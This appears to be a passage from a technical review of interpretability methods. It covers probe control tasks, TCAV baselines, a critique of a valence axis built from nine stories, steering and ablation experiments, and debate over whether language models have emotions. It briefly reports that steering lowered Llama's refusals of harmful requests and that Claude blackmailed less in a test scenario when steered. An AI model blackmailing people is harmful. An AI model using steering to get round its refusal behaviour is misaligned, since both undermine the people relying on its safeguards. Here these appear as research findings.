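Other researchers have questioned the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below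 its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but it was the most selective by the study's other tests. The researchers doubt that success on a control task always comes from the probe alone.

### Random concepts and the TCAV test

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used random concepts as a baseline in a method for image classifiers called TCAV. To ask whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector v. For each zebra image x, she then computes the sensitivity

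S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation and ∇h is the gradient of the network's score for "zebra" with respect to that activation. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive S, so it measures whether the direction affects an output and not whether it agrees with human ratings.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images as the negative examples, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared the scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. The average score of these random vectors was often very close to 0.5.

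A serious weakness of the original t-test is that even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough runs. For example, scores that average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10 give a t of 4.5 over 500 runs. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false-positive rate of 100% for this test. One likely reason is that all the runs share the same positive images, so even a meaningless set can produce consistent scores. The paper replaces the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels, refits the vector each time, and compares the real result with the full spread of shuffled ones.

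Later work has studied how unstable the scores are. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that they can vary between runs depending on which random images are chosen, and gives rules for how many to use. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the count of positive sensitivities with a smoother score.

The random concept is the part of TCAV that is useful for testing a direction against human ratings. A researcher who built a valence direction from generated stories can use the same prompts, topics and writer to build directions for twenty unrelated contrasts, such as morning against evening or trains against buses. If several of these correlate with valence ratings at 0.3 or more, a correlation of 0.35 for the valence direction is unimpressive. Shuffled labels can't reveal this, because two shuffled groups contain the same mixture of stories, whereas the two sides of a real contrast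 may differ in length, style or mood. Some of the unrelated contrasts will have a slight valence, so the researcher needs many of them.

### Untrained networks and static embeddings

An untrained network has the tested model's architecture but random weights. It still gives different tokens different vectors, so a probe can memorise words from it. On new words, the probe should do about as well as guessing, unless those words share tokens with the construction set. A good score on an untrained network is therefore a sign of repeated vocabulary or an overly flexible probe. Random weights don't encode the similarity in meaning between "delighted" and "joyful", so beating this baseline shows only that training made some difference.

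Static word embeddings are a much stronger baseline, because they contain associations learned from large amounts of text. Barenholtz's averages of static word vectors separated emotion stories with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. A direction in a large model that reached 0.90 on the same stories would be only slightly better. Such a small gain would show that the test hardly requires the model to understand how the words fit together. It would not show that the model fails to represent emotion, since the static vectors also contain real information about it.

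Crossed stimuli can make such an improvement much easier to see. Suppose a method gives every word a fixed score and adds up the scores. In the four statements about Paris, the two true statements together contain exactly the same words as the two false ones, so the method must give both pairs the same total. A direction that scores the true pair reliably higher across many cities must depend on how the words combine.

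## A valence direction built from nine stories, examined test by test

Few studies of a single direction have used as many controls as *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, a 2026 preprint by Radwan and colleagues. They built a valence axis from nine very short stories and compared it with human ratings, nonsense words, random directions, other concepts and EEG (the brain's electrical activity, recorded from the scalp). The axis clearly agrees with valence ratings, but none of the controls tests whether it follows valence more closely than arousal or dominance.

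### From nine stories to an axis

Radwan and colleagues wrote one story of one to three sentences for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, neutral, amusement, inspiration, joy and tenderness. They then did the following in each of 14 language models:

1. A Qwen model wrote 50 paraphrases of each story.
2. The researchers ran the paraphrases through the tested model and took the last token's activation at the last layer but one.
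3. They averaged the 50 activations for each story, which gave nine means.
4. They took the first principal component of the nine means as the valence axis and set its sign so that joy scored above zero.

This component accounted for 41 to 58% of the variance among the nine means, depending on the model.

The 450 paraphrases provide much less evidence than 450 independent texts would, because each emotion appears in only one situation. The mean for disgust is also the mean for finding mouldy leftovers in a fridge. Valence is also confounded with grammatical person. All four unpleasant stories and the neutral one are about "you", as when a driver cuts you off in traffic, while three of the four pleasant stories are about a puppy, a dancer and a grandparent. If pleasant stories count as 1, the neutral one as 0 and unpleasant ones as −1, valence correlates at 0.75 with the absence of "you".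 An axis built from these stories could therefore partly separate watching something from having it happen to you.

The axis worked much better in some models than in others, although Radwan and colleagues describe it as universal. They projected written descriptions of 28 videos onto it and correlated the scores with viewers' valence ratings. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.94 in six Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B, 0.65 to 0.83 in four other models, and 0.03 to 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B, TinyLlama and BLOOM-560M. With 28 videos, a correlation below 0.37 isn't significantly different from zero, so there is no good evidence that the method found valence in those last three models. Size doesn't explain the failures, since the smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and reached 0.93.

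Six of the seven best models are Qwen3 models, from the same family that wrote the paraphrases. That probably isn't why they did well, since Mistral did equally well on the same text, and van der Ben and colleagues found that models did no better on stories they had written themselves. But agreement among six sizes of Qwen3 is weaker evidence of universality than agreement among six unrelated models would be.

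### Agreement with labels and ratings

The outside tests used material that people had written and labelled for other purposes. SST-2, the main one, contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Test material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | AUC | 0.832 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | AUC | 0.799 |
| IMDB film reviews | AUC | 0.857 |
| Twitter posts | AUC | 0.927 |
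| Yelp reviews | AUC | 0.938 |
| Words from the norms of Warriner and colleagues | Correlation | 0.70 |
| EmoBank sentences | Correlation | 0.49 |

These are good results for an axis built from nine stories without sentiment labels. The single-word correlation of 0.70 is close to the 0.71 that Sun and colleagues obtained on a different lexicon with an axis derived from thousands of labelled texts. The accidental pattern of "you" in the stories can't explain these results, because the word lists and film reviews don't have that pattern.

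The EmoBank result is weaker. The nine-story axis has a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings, which accounts for 24% of their variance. Lyngbaek and colleagues built a direction from Facebook posts that reached 0.66 on the same sentences. The comparison isn't exact, because they had human ratings of those posts to work with and used rank correlations, but it shows that a direction can match the EmoBank ratings more closely than the nine-story axis does.

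On SST-2, a small general-purpose sentence encoder reached 0.793 without a large language model, by scoring each sentence on its similarity to a few prototypes. The axis scored only 0.04 higher. Radwan and colleagues also prompted a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to classify each sentence directly as positive or not, and its answers reached 0.951. The axis therefore captures only part of the information about sentiment that such models' answers can provide.

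### Figures that don't agree

Radwan and colleagues compare the axis with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled SST-2 sentences. In one table, this classifier has an AUC of 0.837, and they conclude that nine stories do nearly as well as thousands of labels. Elsewhere they report 0.951 for a classifier with the same model, layer and number of labels. In those results, 100 labels are enough to reach 0.878, and the axis performs like a classifier trained on somewhat fewer than 100. Their conclusion holds only if 0.837 is the correct figure.

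The axis's own score varies too. With 50 paraphrases per story, it is 0.832 in one table and 0.837 in another, and a bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 0.844 to 0.890. An interval for the headline result should contain 0.832, so this one was probably computed for a different version of the axis. Radwan and colleagues mention that the results on the other four sentiment collections may include some from earlier versions.

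None of this casts much doubt on the agreement with valence, since all the scores are well above 0.5, but it makes small differences between conditions hard to trust. No corrected version or published reply seems to have appeared yet. The researchers have promised to release their code only once the paper is accepted, but they printed all nine stories, so others can rebuild the axis.

### Nonsense words and random directions

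To test whether the axis came from the form of the stories, Radwan and colleagues replaced every content word in the stories with an invented word that sounds English. They kept the grammar and the function words, including "you", and built a new axis from these versions. Its AUC on SST-2 was about 0.52, so sentence structure alone doesn't produce the result.

The nonsense stories remove valence along with all other meaning, including arousal, danger and specific content such as puppies and mouldy food. This control would therefore have affected an axis that followed any of these in the same way. A more informative version would keep the words meaningful and change only one attribute, for example by making the pleasant stories calmer.

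Random directions had an AUC of about 0.51 on SST-2 and typically correlated with the word ratings at about 0.10 in absolute value. The axis scored far above both, but a direction built the same way from nine unrelated stories would have been a harder baseline.

Radwan and colleagues also checked how much sentiment information lies outside the axis. A logistic regression on Qwen3-4B's full activations had an AUC of 0.909 on SST-2. When they removed the axis and retrained the classifier, the AUC was 0.907. The drop was small, though much larger than for random directions (z = 9.8, against 20 of them). They acknowledge that the axis is one of several directions that carry sentiment.

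### An arousal axis that failed

Radwan and colleagues then wrote nine stories that ran from low to high arousal and built an arousal axis in the same way. The axis hardly worked on text, where it correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.01 to 0.06 on EmoBank and at no more than 0.18 on the Warriner words. An axis built from images with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, reached a correlation of 0.80 with arousal ratings of photographs.

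They argue that the failure rules out the trivial explanation that the recipe turns any set of graded stories into an axis whose scores match people's ratings. That is a fair conclusion about the recipe, but it doesn't show whether the valence axis follows arousal. Testing that requires correlating the valence axis's scores with arousal ratings, and they report that correlation only for the arousal axis. The valence axis could contain a good deal of arousal even if the recipe can't isolate arousal.

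The failure doesn't show much about how models represent arousal either. Radwan and colleagues suggest that arousal is spread over many dimensions or represented nonlinearly. The stories may also have caused the failure, because van der Ben and colleagues found that their arousal correlations roughly doubled when a different model wrote the stories.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* includes the missing comparison for a different axis. The replication built vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model and compared their principal components with ratings of 45 emotions:

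| | Valence ratings | Arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Second component | −0.02 | 0.67 |

Each component correlates with one attribute and hardly at all with the other. The first component's correlation with arousal is −0.13, but with 45 emotions the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.17, so the two could still be modestly correlated. The separation is encouraging for valence axes in general, but a component computed from 171 emotion vectors may behave differently from one computed from nine.

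### Twenty other concepts

The recipe also produced axes for 20 other concepts, including politeness, urgency, sarcasm and concreteness, each from its own nine stories. On held-out stories, 17 of the 20 separated the two ends of their concept with an AUC of at least 0.95. An axis for toxicity, which Radwan and colleagues tested on real internet comments, reached only 0.59. They suggest that toxicity may need more than one dimension or that Qwen's toxic stories may have been too mild. The test material also differed, so the other axes may have scored high partly because their test stories resembled the stories used to build them.

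They then applied every axis to every concept's stories. The average AUC was 0.97 when the axis and the stories belonged to the same concept and 0.83 when they didn't. They interpreted this difference as evidence that the recipe finds directions specific to each concept. The difference does rule out the extreme case in which all 20 axes are identical, because identical axes would have the same AUC on a given set of stories.

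But 0.83 is a very high score for the wrong axis. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two groups are equally large, an AUC can be converted into a correlation with the group label:

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), r = d/√(d² + 4)

Here d is the distance between the group means in standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of 0.80, and an AUC of 0.83 to a correlation of 0.56. The product rule for shared factors implies that an axis following only its own concept would reach a correlation of 0.56 on another concept's stories if the two concepts correlated at 0.56/0.80 = 0.70 in those stories.

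Radwan and colleagues describe the 20 concepts as unrelated. An average correlation of 0.70 between unrelated concepts would mean the stories were badly confounded. The alternative is that the axes follow something besides their own concepts, such as how dramatic the writing is. Either way, the matrix is poor evidence of selectivity. The calculation is rough because it treats averages as typical cases, and 11 of the axes had a perfect AUC of 1 on their own stories.

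They also reversed the sign of an axis whenever that improved its score. With 20 test stories per concept, this would raise the average score of a useless axis from 0.50 to about 0.61, which makes the 0.83 only somewhat less alarming.

The overlap between concepts appears broad. The sarcasm axis had the highest average on other concepts' stories, at 0.89, and even the two most specific axes, decisiveness and complexity, averaged 0.78. Axes for other concepts separated urgent from non-urgent stories at 0.97 on average, as well as the typical axis does on its own concept, and concrete from abstract stories at 0.94. Concreteness should have little to do with envy or politeness, so a score this high suggests that the stories at the two ends of these scales also differ in style, length or subject.

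A happiness axis is the closest of these to valence. It separated happy from unhappy stories with a score of 0.912, but it also separated polite from impolite ones with a score of 0.793. After the researchers subtracted the part of the axis that lay along politeness, the happiness score rose to 0.988 and the politeness score fell to 0.560. The original axis had therefore included a politeness-related component that made it worse at detecting happiness. The nine-story valence axis needs the same check before anyone treats it as selective.

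### Brain recordings of 28 videos

Radwan and colleagues also compared the axis with EEG recordings from *A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 123 people watched 28 video clips, four neutral and three for each of the eight other emotions in the stories. Radwan and colleagues averaged the recordings over people and computed the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at 32 electrodes, which gave 160 numbers per clip. They then used ridge regression to predict each clip's score on the axis from these numbers. For Qwen3-4B, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.80, compared with 0.07 for a random direction.

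The comparison with a random direction makes it unlikely that the regression fitted only noise, but the result adds little to the evidence about the axis. For these clips, the axis scores correlate with viewers' valence ratings at 0.944, and the same brain data predict those ratings with a correlation of 0.86. If the brain recordings are related to the axis only through rated valence, the correlation for the axis should be about 0.944 × 0.86 = 0.81, almost exactly what the researchers found. Any other score that matched the ratings equally well should have given about the same result.

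They also looked for the single electrode and frequency band with the strongest relation to the axis. It was at the back of the head, in the fastest band:

| Clips | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.478 |
| Without anger (25) | 0.327 |
| Anger, amusement and tenderness (9) | 0.870 |
| The other six categories (19) | −0.015 |

The correlation of 0.870 comes entirely from nine clips, three of anger and six of warm or funny scenes, so it depends on extreme groups. It is also inflated if the researchers picked these three categories, from the 84 possible sets of three out of nine, because they fitted best. Radwan and colleagues are open about this and call the effect a contrast between anger and warm emotions. The other 19 clips include fear, disgust, sadness and joy, and a signal that followed valence should have distinguished joy from the other three.

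Even the 0.478 isn't clearly above chance, because it is the largest of 160 correlations. If all 160 were independent and unrelated to the axis, the largest would average about 0.52 in absolute value over 28 clips. With only 20 independent correlations, it would still average about 0.41. The researchers handled this better in a second dataset with 45 clips, where they also selected the best electrode and band for each of 200 random directions. The axis's best correlation was 0.616, and 95% of the random directions stayed below 0.478. This is reasonable evidence of some relation between brain signals and the axis, but it doesn't show that the relation is specific to valence.

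Another analysis used 36 trained versions of networks that recognise emotions from EEG. The more accurate a network was, the more closely its main component followed the valence axis, with a correlation of 0.885. But the same correlations for 1,000 random directions ranged from −0.95 to 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.62. The valence result was at the 93.5th percentile, which gives a one-sided p of 0.066, yet a figure caption describes the result as specific. In the appendix, the researchers are more careful and rely on a different measure.

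Attributes other than valence could also produce the brain results. Radwan and colleagues attribute the signal to the visual processing of high-arousal clips. Facial expressions may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues removed eye movements from the recordings but left users to handle muscle activity, which overlaps with the fastest band. Chen and colleagues also collected ratings of arousal, liking and familiarity for every clip, and Radwan and colleagues could have controlled for these. With only 28 clips, the result would still be imprecise. A partial correlation of 0.40 after controlling for all three would have a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

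Ma and Li (2026) used a stricter comparison in their study of people listening to a Mandarin audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They tested whether brain activity tracks emotional information that neither the sound nor ordinary word embeddings can explain. The equivalent for the videos would be to control for each clip's brightness, movement, sound and subject.

### Tests that would settle selectivity

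The most useful missing test is to correlate the researchers' existing word scores with valence, arousal and dominance, and compute the partial correlations. This needs no new data, because the Warriner norms cover all three attributes. If valence and dominance overlap as much as in the earlier invented matrix, an axis that followed only valence should correlate with dominance at about 0.50. A correlation of 0.65 would mean that the axis also contains dominance or something related to it. With nearly 14,000 words, the correlation would be accurate to about 0.01.

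The same comparison is possible for sentences, because *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) includes human ratings of arousal and dominance as well as valence. It also has separate ratings for the emotion a writer expresses and the emotion a reader feels. Correlating the axis with both sets of valence ratings would show which it follows more closely.

The 20 other axes should go through the valence tests too. If the axes for complexity or urgency separate positive from negative film reviews at 0.75, the valence axis's 0.832 is only a small improvement on what this recipe produces for the wrong concept. If they score near 0.55, the valence axis has passed a much harder test than the comparison with random directions.

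Finally, the axis should be rebuilt from stories that cover every combination of valence, arousal and dominance, with several situations for each combination and "you" in half of the stories. A calm pleasant story might describe an afternoon in a hammock, and an exciting pleasant one might describe a last-minute goal. If the new axis gives nearly the same word scores as the old one, the incidental details of the original nine stories had little effect on the scores. Testing both axes on similar stories not used to build either would then show how strongly each axis responds to arousal and dominance when valence stays the same.

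## From a selective correlation to claims about use and meaning

If the nine-story valence axis passed all of these tests and its scores followed only valence, we would know what information the direction carries. We would still not know whether the model uses that information, or whether the model itself is in a pleasant or unpleasant state. Researchers often combine these claims in the phrase "the model represents valence", although each needs its own evidence.

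| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Valence can be read from the activations | A probe predicts the labels of new texts better than its baselines do |
| The direction follows valence in degree | Projections correlate with graded ratings, including within groups of similar stimuli |
| The direction follows valence selectively | Correlations with control attributes are no higher than expected, and crossed stimuli give the same answer |
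| The model uses the direction | Adding or removing the direction changes behaviour as predicted, and more than comparable directions do |
| The model is in a pleasant or unpleasant state | A theory of what such a state does, and evidence that something in the model does it |

Human norms and control stimuli are relevant only to the first three rows. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, makes similar distinctions. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe finds it in inputs like the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the researcher changes the inputs that the attribute depends on. For steerability, the study compares the robot's actions after steering along the direction with its actions after a real change in the input. This is stricter than the usual test, which only checks whether the output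 changes in the expected way.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction w to an activation h, giving h + αw. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, or sets selected neurons to zero. Steering tests whether pushing along the direction can change the output, while ablation tests whether the model's normal output depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early use of ablation by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

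Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether their emotion vectors influence Claude's preferences or only accompany them. They split the 64 activities into two groups of equal size. For one group, they scaled an emotion vector to half the average length of an activation and added it to the activations at the activities' tokens. Then they had the model choose between all the pairs again. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against another would win 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

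Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how strongly the vector had originally correlated with preference. The 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation is 0.72 to 0.92, but this is somewhat too narrow because many of the emotions resemble each other. This is good evidence that the vectors contain something that influences the model's stated preferences.

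The correlation is weaker evidence that 35 separate emotions matter. If the model's choices depended only on a single good–bad direction, each emotion vector would predict and shift preferences roughly in proportion to its overlap with that direction. The correlation could then be high even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility affected the choices. Removing the first principal component from all the vectors and repeating the experiment would help separate the two explanations.

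The experiment also didn't test the component that had correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's assessment of this and similar studies, Williams (2026) points out that the researchers steered only with vectors for specific emotions. He also notes that steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made Claude less likely to blackmail someone in a scenario where it could. Valence alone can't explain that result. A direction may influence one behaviour and not another, so a claim that the model uses a direction should name the behaviour.

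### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence and arousal axes while it responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A model trained on the EmoBank ratings scored the responses for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. The table shows the score changes at the greatest steering strength.

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
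| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | close to 0 | +0.50 |
| Towards low arousal | close to 0 | −0.16 |

Steering arousal left valence nearly unchanged, but steering valence in either direction raised arousal. Steering towards "pleasant" raised arousal about as much as steering along the arousal axis itself. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

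That explains why both changes are positive, but not why one is more than twice the other when valence moved by almost the same amount. The two changes can be written as 0.355 ± 0.135, where 0.355 is the part that doesn't depend on the sign of the push, as their explanation predicts. The 0.135 part does depend on the sign, which suggests that the valence axis also has a linear arousal component, unless the automatic scorer treats pleasant text as more arousing than people do.

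Small differences at this strength may not mean much, because strong steering often damages the text. In separate tests with the same model and maximum strength, 84–94% of responses under negative valence steering and 29–71% under arousal steering were "out of distribution", meaning unlike the model's normal output. At less than half that strength, the share was below 2%, so a comparison at that strength would be more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that human ratings would also help.

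### Ablating concreteness neurons

In the conference abstract *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) report an ablation in two models. They found the neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness, set them to zero, and measured how well each model's concreteness ratings still agreed with people's.

| Correlation with human ratings | Gemma2-9B-IT | Qwen3-8B |
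|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.472 | 0.740 |
| Random neurons ablated | 0.423 | 0.695 |
| Concreteness neurons ablated | 0.189 | 0.660 |

In Gemma, ablating the concreteness neurons lowered the correlation by 0.234 more than ablating random ones. In Qwen the difference was only 0.035, and random ablation alone produced more than half of the total drop. The Gemma result is reasonable evidence that the model relies on the chosen neurons when it rates concreteness. For Qwen, the information may be spread over many more neurons, or the difference may be noise. Yao and colleagues also measured how well the model's activations predicted activity in one brain region, and in Qwen random ablation improved that score by 0.032. Although this is a different measure, a shift of that size from ablating random neurons is a reason to be cautious about the 0.035 difference.

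The abstract gives one random-ablation figure for each model. Repeating the ablation with, say, 100 random sets of neurons would show how much that figure varies. The random neurons should also be about as active as the chosen ones, since silencing more active neurons may do more damage whatever they encode. The researcher should also have the ablated model rate valence. If those ratings worsen by the same amount, the ablation has impaired the model's general ability to rate words rather than something specific to concreteness.

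### Why an unselective direction can steer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers according to a direction u, which follows dominance. The log-odds of the first answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) rise by one for each unit of activation along u. Adding αw to the activation then changes the log-odds by

α(w · u)

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains steering with the same inner product but also includes a decay in the effect that this simple version omits.

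Let w be a valence direction with a cosine of 0.5 to u. With α = 4, the log-odds rise by 2, which raises an answer's probability from 50% to 88%. The researcher would naturally report that the model uses valence to choose, although this invented model uses only dominance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.016 to u, so a push of the same size along it changes the probability by less than two percentage points. Beating random directions is therefore too easy a test of whether the model uses a direction, just as it was for correlations.

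A better comparison is to steer with u, the direction of the control attribute. In this example, steering with u at the same strength raises the probability to 98%. The researcher can also remove the component of w along u and steer with the rest, which would have no effect here.

Sun and colleagues report a real case in which overlap may explain much of the steering effect. Their arousal axis correlated with human ratings of words at only 0.23, yet steering along it at a fairly high strength lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, while random directions had almost no effect. Most of Llama's refusals began with "I can't", and many of its helpful answers with "Here". The researchers argue that the axes overlap with the output vectors of such tokens, so steering makes some opening words more likely than others. When they froze the scores of 21 of these tokens after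 the first position, refusals fell to 26.0% even without steering, while freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing.

The experiment shows convincingly that the opening tokens matter for refusal, but direct overlap is probably only part of how arousal steering affects them. The average positions of the refusal and compliance tokens differ by 0.023 on the valence axis and by about 0.007 on the arousal axis. On those figures valence steering should have been the more effective, but arousal steering controlled refusal more consistently. (The angle that the researchers report between the two groups of tokens implies the opposite, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

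In either case, steering success alone doesn't show that the model uses arousal to determine whether to refuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls what steering finds a "control handle". To claim that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation, a researcher also needs evidence that it works across different kinds of input and specifically affects the intended concept.

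*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) provides some of this further evidence. The researchers trained a probe to predict how strongly Gemma-3-27B prefers each of several thousand tasks. When the model chose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction to the first task's tokens and subtracting it from the second's moved the chance of choosing the first between about 0.01 and 0.99, depending on the sign. A random direction had no effect. The probe's direction also separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations. This could mean the model prefers truth, or that the direction carries information about truth as well as preference.

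Steering can't settle this, but changing the model's persona provides some evidence. With the default persona, the model's activations scored higher on the direction for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the order reversed. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, which receives the same words, showed no reversal. This makes it less likely that the direction tracks only a fixed property of the tasks, such as their topic.

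### Why a selective direction can fail to steer

A model could store valence in two coordinates that always have the same value, while its later layers use only the second. The direction (1, 0) would then match valence perfectly and track nothing else, but adding or removing it would change only the first coordinate, so the output would stay the same. The direction (0, 1) would give each text the same score as (1, 0), and it would steer the model. No set of ratings or control stimuli could distinguish the two directions, because they differ only in their effect on later layers.

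Real directions may lie between these extremes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identified the directions in which changes most affect later layers, then trained probes restricted to those directions. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones, especially in early and middle layers, and their median accuracy at detecting a concept was only slightly lower (90.4%, compared with 93.8%). So the ordinary probes had relied partly on information that helped prediction but had little effect on the output.

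*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a truth probe. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ablated either the features most closely aligned with the probe or features chosen partly by how active they are. Ablating the second set changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the first.

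The choice of layer also matters. Gilg and colleagues found that their probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering was effective only between layers 17 and 26. The later layers may hold a record of an evaluation that the model has already used. A researcher who steers only at the layer with the highest correlation could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use preference.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better control either. The preference probe predicted Qwen-3.5-122B's choices more accurately than Gemma's (r = 0.94 against 0.87), but Williams reports that steering had no effect in Qwen. He also found that ablating the preference direction left Gemma's natural choices essentially unchanged. Steering with the direction can push Gemma's choices almost anywhere, but Gemma seems able to choose normally without it, so the direction is probably at most one part of the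 mechanism.

Failed steering is also weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers could detect when a medical model was likely to fail but couldn't correct the failures by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Erasing the same information from the activations lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was apparently using the information, but in a way that adding a fixed vector couldn't improve.

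### Human norms as ground truth

A direction is named for its agreement with human norms, so the name is only as reliable as the norms. Each norm is an average rating. If half the raters give a word 2 for valence and half give it 8, its norm is 5, the same as for a word that everyone finds neutral. If a direction matched the ratings of either half, its value for this word would be scored as an error.

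Most norms also come from ratings of isolated words, so raters have to imagine a typical context. "Shot" means something different to a nurse, a photographer and a soldier. A model's score for "shot" in "a shot of espresso" should differ from the word's norm, and closer agreement would be a fault. Ratings of whole sentences, or of separate senses as in the Glasgow norms, reduce this problem.

The norms may also have been in the model's training data, since such files are easy to find online. Memorised ratings could affect both the ratings a researcher asks the model for and the projections of its activations, though the threat is more obvious for the former. To check, she can have people rate sentences written after the model's training ended, then compare the correlation on those sentences with the correlation on the published norms, adjusting for the spread of the ratings.

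A model trained without any norms files would still not be independent of the raters, because it would have learned from reviews, novels and letters by people who use words much as the raters do. Agreement between its projections and the norms is evidence that it learned how people talk about pleasant and unpleasant things, which it could do without anything being pleasant or unpleasant for it.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this when they call the valence structure of their vectors unsurprising, since even simple embeddings might show it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong correlation with human valence ratings has a probability of 0.95 if the model has states that work like emotions, and 0.90 if it has only ordinary word associations. Finding the correlation would multiply the odds in favour of emotion-like states by only 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06. Failing to find it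 would halve them (0.05/0.10).

The correlation is therefore mainly a check on the labels, and it justifies calling the main axis "valence". Evidence for anything more has to come from results that word associations can't produce, such as the response to the Tylenol doses.

### From an emotion concept to an emotion

A direction that matches human ratings of fear, even perfectly, doesn't show that the model is afraid, just as a novelist can represent a character's fear while feeling calm. No one would conclude that a model is concrete because it has a direction for concreteness, but the mistake is easier to make with emotions because "the model represents fear" sounds close to "the model is afraid".

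Sofroniew and colleagues give several reasons for not drawing this inference. One is that the vectors aren't specific to any one character. They generated dialogues in which the user's and the assistant's emotions varied independently, and found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular, for the other party's emotion. Both sets worked the same way for the user and the assistant, and they found very similar vectors when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". People, by contrast, usually experience their emotions from a single point of view.

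Human emotions also last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The mixed probe was an attempt to find a lasting state, but it failed on natural text after passing on held-out dialogues. The researchers don't rule out a lasting state that their methods miss. Alternatively, the model could use attention to look up an earlier emotion when needed, without keeping it active in between. A language model also lacks the heartbeat, hormones and facial expressions that accompany human emotions.

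They conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model feels anything. Most functional accounts require at least that an emotion influence behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), for example, sets feeling aside but holds that a pattern with no causal effects would not count as an emotion. The steering results can show this influence, whereas a correlation with norms can't.

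In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In their view, an emotion interprets a situation and then reorganises how a person deals with it, as when fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They regard the vectors as learned representations of what emotion words mean, which change the output as any other feature of the context would. They say they would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion-like representations produced sustained changes in attention, processing speed and responses.

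They argue that consistent vectors look more like word meanings than like emotions, because brain studies find no consistent neural signature for each human emotion. This argument is not very strong, because averaging over many stories gives a single vector no matter how much the individual cases vary. They also state that the model's attention doesn't narrow. But a language model's attention depends on its activations, so steering with "afraid" could change which earlier words the model draws on. The researchers could measure whether it does.

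Williams treats such effects as untested, which seems more accurate. He agrees that the candidate states are positive or negative, vary in strength, and arise in suitable situations without anyone asking about them. But beliefs about value, preferences, and beliefs about how a character feels could have these properties too. Pleasure and displeasure should also motivate an agent to seek more or less of something, including by changing its own state, as when a person takes a painkiller for a headache. They should belong to the agent itself and bias its attention, memory and judgement. He concludes that the current evidence neither establishes nor rules out such states in language models.

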